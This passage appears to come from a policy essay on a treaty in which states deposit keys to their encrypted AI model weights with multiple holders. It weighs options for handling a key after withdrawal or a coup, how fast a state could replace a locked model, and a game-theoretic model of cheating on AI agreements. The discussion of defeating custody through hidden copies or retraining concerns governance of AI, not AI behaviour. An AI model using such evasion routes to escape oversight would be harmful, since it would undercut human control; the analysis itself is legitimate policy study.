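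The Bank of England held about 31 tonnes of gold, worth nearly $2 billion, for Venezuela's central bank when two rival governments claimed it. Nicolás Maduro's government asked for the gold back, but Britain had recognized the opposition leader Juan Guaidó as interim president in 2019, and his appointees told the bank to keep it. In December 2021, Britain's Supreme Court ruled that judges had to follow the British government's recognition of Guaidó. The opposition dissolved his interim government about a year later, but Maduro never got the gold.

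Each of the nine governments holding keys would decide for itself whom to recognize. If five supported one claimant and four the other, neither claimant could collect the six shares needed to unlock the model. Keeping the model locked may be the safest result after a coup, but it would be hard on hospitals that used it every day. The treaty could let the holders renew existing civilian approvals while refusing new ones.

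The holders would also need a way to freeze requests quickly. A new regime that seized the foreign ministry might get the credentials A uses to sign its requests, and the modules would accept the regime's requests as genuine.

### Five fates for a deposited key

The parties can return A's key, keep it, destroy it, transfer it to another custodian, or release it to the remaining parties. The comparison below assumes nine holders, none under A's control, and a threshold of six.

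| Fate | Who gains | Who can obstruct it | What the parties can verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return | A, which can use its model freely | Any four holders | A can test the key, but the holders cannot prove that they kept no copy |
| Continued custody | The other parties, as long as A has no substitute | A, by using a hidden copy or training a new model | The holders can show that their shares still work, but not that A has no other copy |
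| Destruction | States that fear the model more than they want it | Any six holders who secretly keep their shares | Witnesses can watch the modules being crushed, but cannot rule out copies |
| Transfer | Whichever side trusts the new custodian more | Any four holders | The new custodian can test the key, but the old one cannot prove that it kept no copy |
| Release to the remaining parties | Parties that also have the encrypted weights | Any four holders, or A if it has the only encrypted file | The recipients can test the key at once, but nobody can take it back |

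The holders can test a key without decrypting the model. Someone encrypts a harmless message with the matching public key, and six holders decrypt it together.

A state is much more likely to sign a treaty that guarantees the return of its key. After getting the key back, the state should encrypt the model with a new one and destroy the old encrypted files, including any backups abroad, in case former holders kept their shares of the old key.

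Continued custody resembles a 2004 German proposal that Bunn and Rhinelander describe. Germany wanted safeguards to remain forever on nuclear equipment and knowledge that a state had acquired through NPT membership, even if the state left the treaty. France wanted a departing state to return what other countries had supplied. That might have recovered little from North Korea, which had copied its reactor from a published British design and probably mined most of its own uranium. The French rule would suit a model that A had borrowed from B, but not A's own model, which no other state supplied.

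If four of the nine holders destroy their shares and every backup, the other five can never recover the key, even if they dishonestly keep their own shares. But destruction is permanent, and a later government in A that wanted to rejoin would have nothing to deposit or use. Destruction could also endanger the treaty, because Article 61 of the Vienna Convention allows a party to withdraw if an object indispensable to carrying out the treaty has been destroyed, unless that party's own breach caused the destruction.

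Transferring custody of the key is most useful when the dispute is about the custodian, such as when its host state has sanctioned state A. Releasing the key to the remaining parties might deter state A from leaving, but it could spread a dangerous model, as could opening a sealed deposit after a breach.

The four situations call for different treatment of the keys. Returning the key after a fixed notice period suits a lawful withdrawal, and keeping it in custody suits a suspension or a disputed government. If the treaty collapses, it is fairest to return every state's key at the same hour. The treaty would have to set aside money and staff for this in advance, because a collapsing organization may be unable to pay anyone to do it.

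Key holders can withdraw too. If one leaves, the others can replace its share, but if four leave without cooperating, the key becomes effectively unusable. If six leave together, they take control of the key with them.

Scher and colleagues would make leaving much harder. Their draft requires twelve months' notice, during which the departing state must hand over its large clusters of AI chips and its chipmaking equipment, or make them permanently inoperable. If the state later tries to build superintelligence, it remains subject to "protective actions", which can include military strikes. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the handover goes beyond the precedents they found. They also suggest stronger barriers, such as kill switches that let the United States and China shut down each other's chips, or important data centers placed in third countries that could confiscate them.

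The Executive Council would have to approve where the chips went, so its consensus rule might let the United States or China veto the arrangements for its own withdrawal. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, avoids this by giving the job to an international agency under a 15-member council that decides most matters by majority.

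### What A can do before the notice expires

A notice period gives the other parties time to react, but it also gives A time to train a replacement model that isn't locked. Suppose A trained its original model on 100,000 GPUs in 90 days and deposited the key a year ago. At the slowest rate that Barnett cites, training an equally capable model now takes a third of the computation. Suppose also that A starts on the day it gives notice and needs two weeks to prepare and two weeks to test the result. These are round figures for illustration.

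| What A does | When it has a usable model | Before three months? | Before twelve months? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts a hidden copy | Within an hour | Yes | Yes |
| Retrains on 100,000 GPUs with today's methods | Day 58 | Yes | Yes |
| Retrains on 100,000 GPUs with the original methods | Day 118 | No | Yes |
| Retrains on 10,000 GPUs with today's methods | Day 328 | No | Yes |
| Retrains on 10,000 GPUs with the original methods | Day 928 | No | No |

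A can start using the hidden copy quickly because it only has to load it. Moving two terabytes at 10 gigabits a second takes about 27 minutes, so no notice period could be short enough to prevent this.

Retraining is easier to stop because it needs a large data center for weeks and A is still bound by the treaty until the notice period ends. Inspectors still on site could see it happening. But North Korea expelled its inspectors two weeks before its withdrawal took effect, and A could do the same or start training before it gave notice.

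A longer notice period, such as twelve months, therefore gives diplomats more time to change A's mind, but without control of A's chips it also gives A time to replace the model, which would leave the custodian's key worth very little. The handover that Scher and colleagues propose would prevent large-scale retraining if it happened early in the notice period. It would do less against a hidden copy, because their draft would require monitoring only of clusters more powerful than 16 NVIDIA H100 chips, and a site running one copy could be near or below that limit.

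The other parties also need to use the notice period. If A's notice of withdrawal automatically started the return of B's key, B would at least not be the only state with a locked model when A left.

### When secret cheating pays

A state that wants an advantage may prefer to stay in the treaty and cheat. Aarne and Petrie analyze this choice with a simple model of two rival powers under an AI agreement. Each can keep to the agreement or secretly break it. Once one discovers that the other has cheated, both abandon the agreement and race. The agreement is stable if

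U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W | D) < 1.

The 1 on the right is the value to each state of continued cooperation. The terms on the left are:

- U(W) is the value of winning the race without a catastrophe, compared with cooperation. A value of 2 means that a state would value winning twice as much.
- P(doom) is the probability that an uncontrolled race ends in a catastrophe for both sides, such as a major war or the loss of control over AI.
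- P(W | D) is the probability that a state wins the race if it is the first to defect, which means to cheat.

Losing the race and suffering a catastrophe both count as zero. The left side is therefore what a state can expect from cheating.

Aarne and Petrie take U(W) = 1.5 and P(doom) = 0.1 as reasonable values. Cheating is then worth less than cooperation as long as P(W | D), the chance of winning by cheating, is below 1 ÷ (1.5 × 0.9), or about 0.74. They think verification could plausibly detect cheating quickly enough that a state would be very unlikely to have so high a chance.

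The result depends heavily on how much states want to win. If U(W) rises to 2, the limit falls to 0.56, so a state would cheat at only slightly better than even odds. A greater danger of catastrophe raises the limit. With U(W) at 2 and P(doom) at one-third, it returns to 0.75.

If a race is dangerous enough, cheating is not worthwhile in this model at any odds of winning. The paper gives the cutoff as P(doom) > 1/U(W), but the correct cutoff from its inequality is P(doom) > 1 − 1/U(W). For U(W) = 1.5, that is one-third, not two-thirds. Aarne and Petrie concede that no real agreement would be this secure, because a state with an overwhelming lead could slow down and reduce the danger. They also note that states would probably prefer defeat by a rival to extinction. Giving defeat a value above zero makes cheating more attractive.

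The paper's most important point for custody is that technical limits can make an agreement less stable than verification alone. Under verification, a state that catches its rival cheating can respond immediately because its own chips are unlocked, which keeps P(W | D) near one-half. If hardware enforces the rules and one state secretly finds a way around the limits, its rivals' chips stay locked while it moves ahead. Physical tampering would probably unlock only a few chips at a time, but a software flaw might unlock a great many.

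Key custody is a limit of the second kind. Suppose A has a hidden copy of its model and B does not. If A's chance of winning is 60% under verification, cheating is worth 1.35 × 0.6 = 0.81, and A does better by cooperating. If A's chance rises to 85% because B's model is locked, cheating is worth about 1.15, and the agreement is no longer stable. The percentages are invented, but they show how locking an honest state's model can make it worthwhile for another state to cheat.

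A verification agreement carries a different danger because, if it breaks down, every state has unrestricted chips that it can immediately use for forbidden work. The resulting race may be faster and more dangerous. In the model, this higher P(doom) makes cheating less attractive, but the danger remains if a state cheats anyway.

A custody treaty could reduce A's advantage by returning B's key within hours of a proven breach, instead of after the Convention's three months. B could then respond almost as quickly as under verification. But a state that wanted its own model back could accuse its rival falsely, so someone other than B would have to confirm the breach. Taking longer to check the evidence would better protect the treaty against false accusations, but it would also give a real cheater a longer lead.
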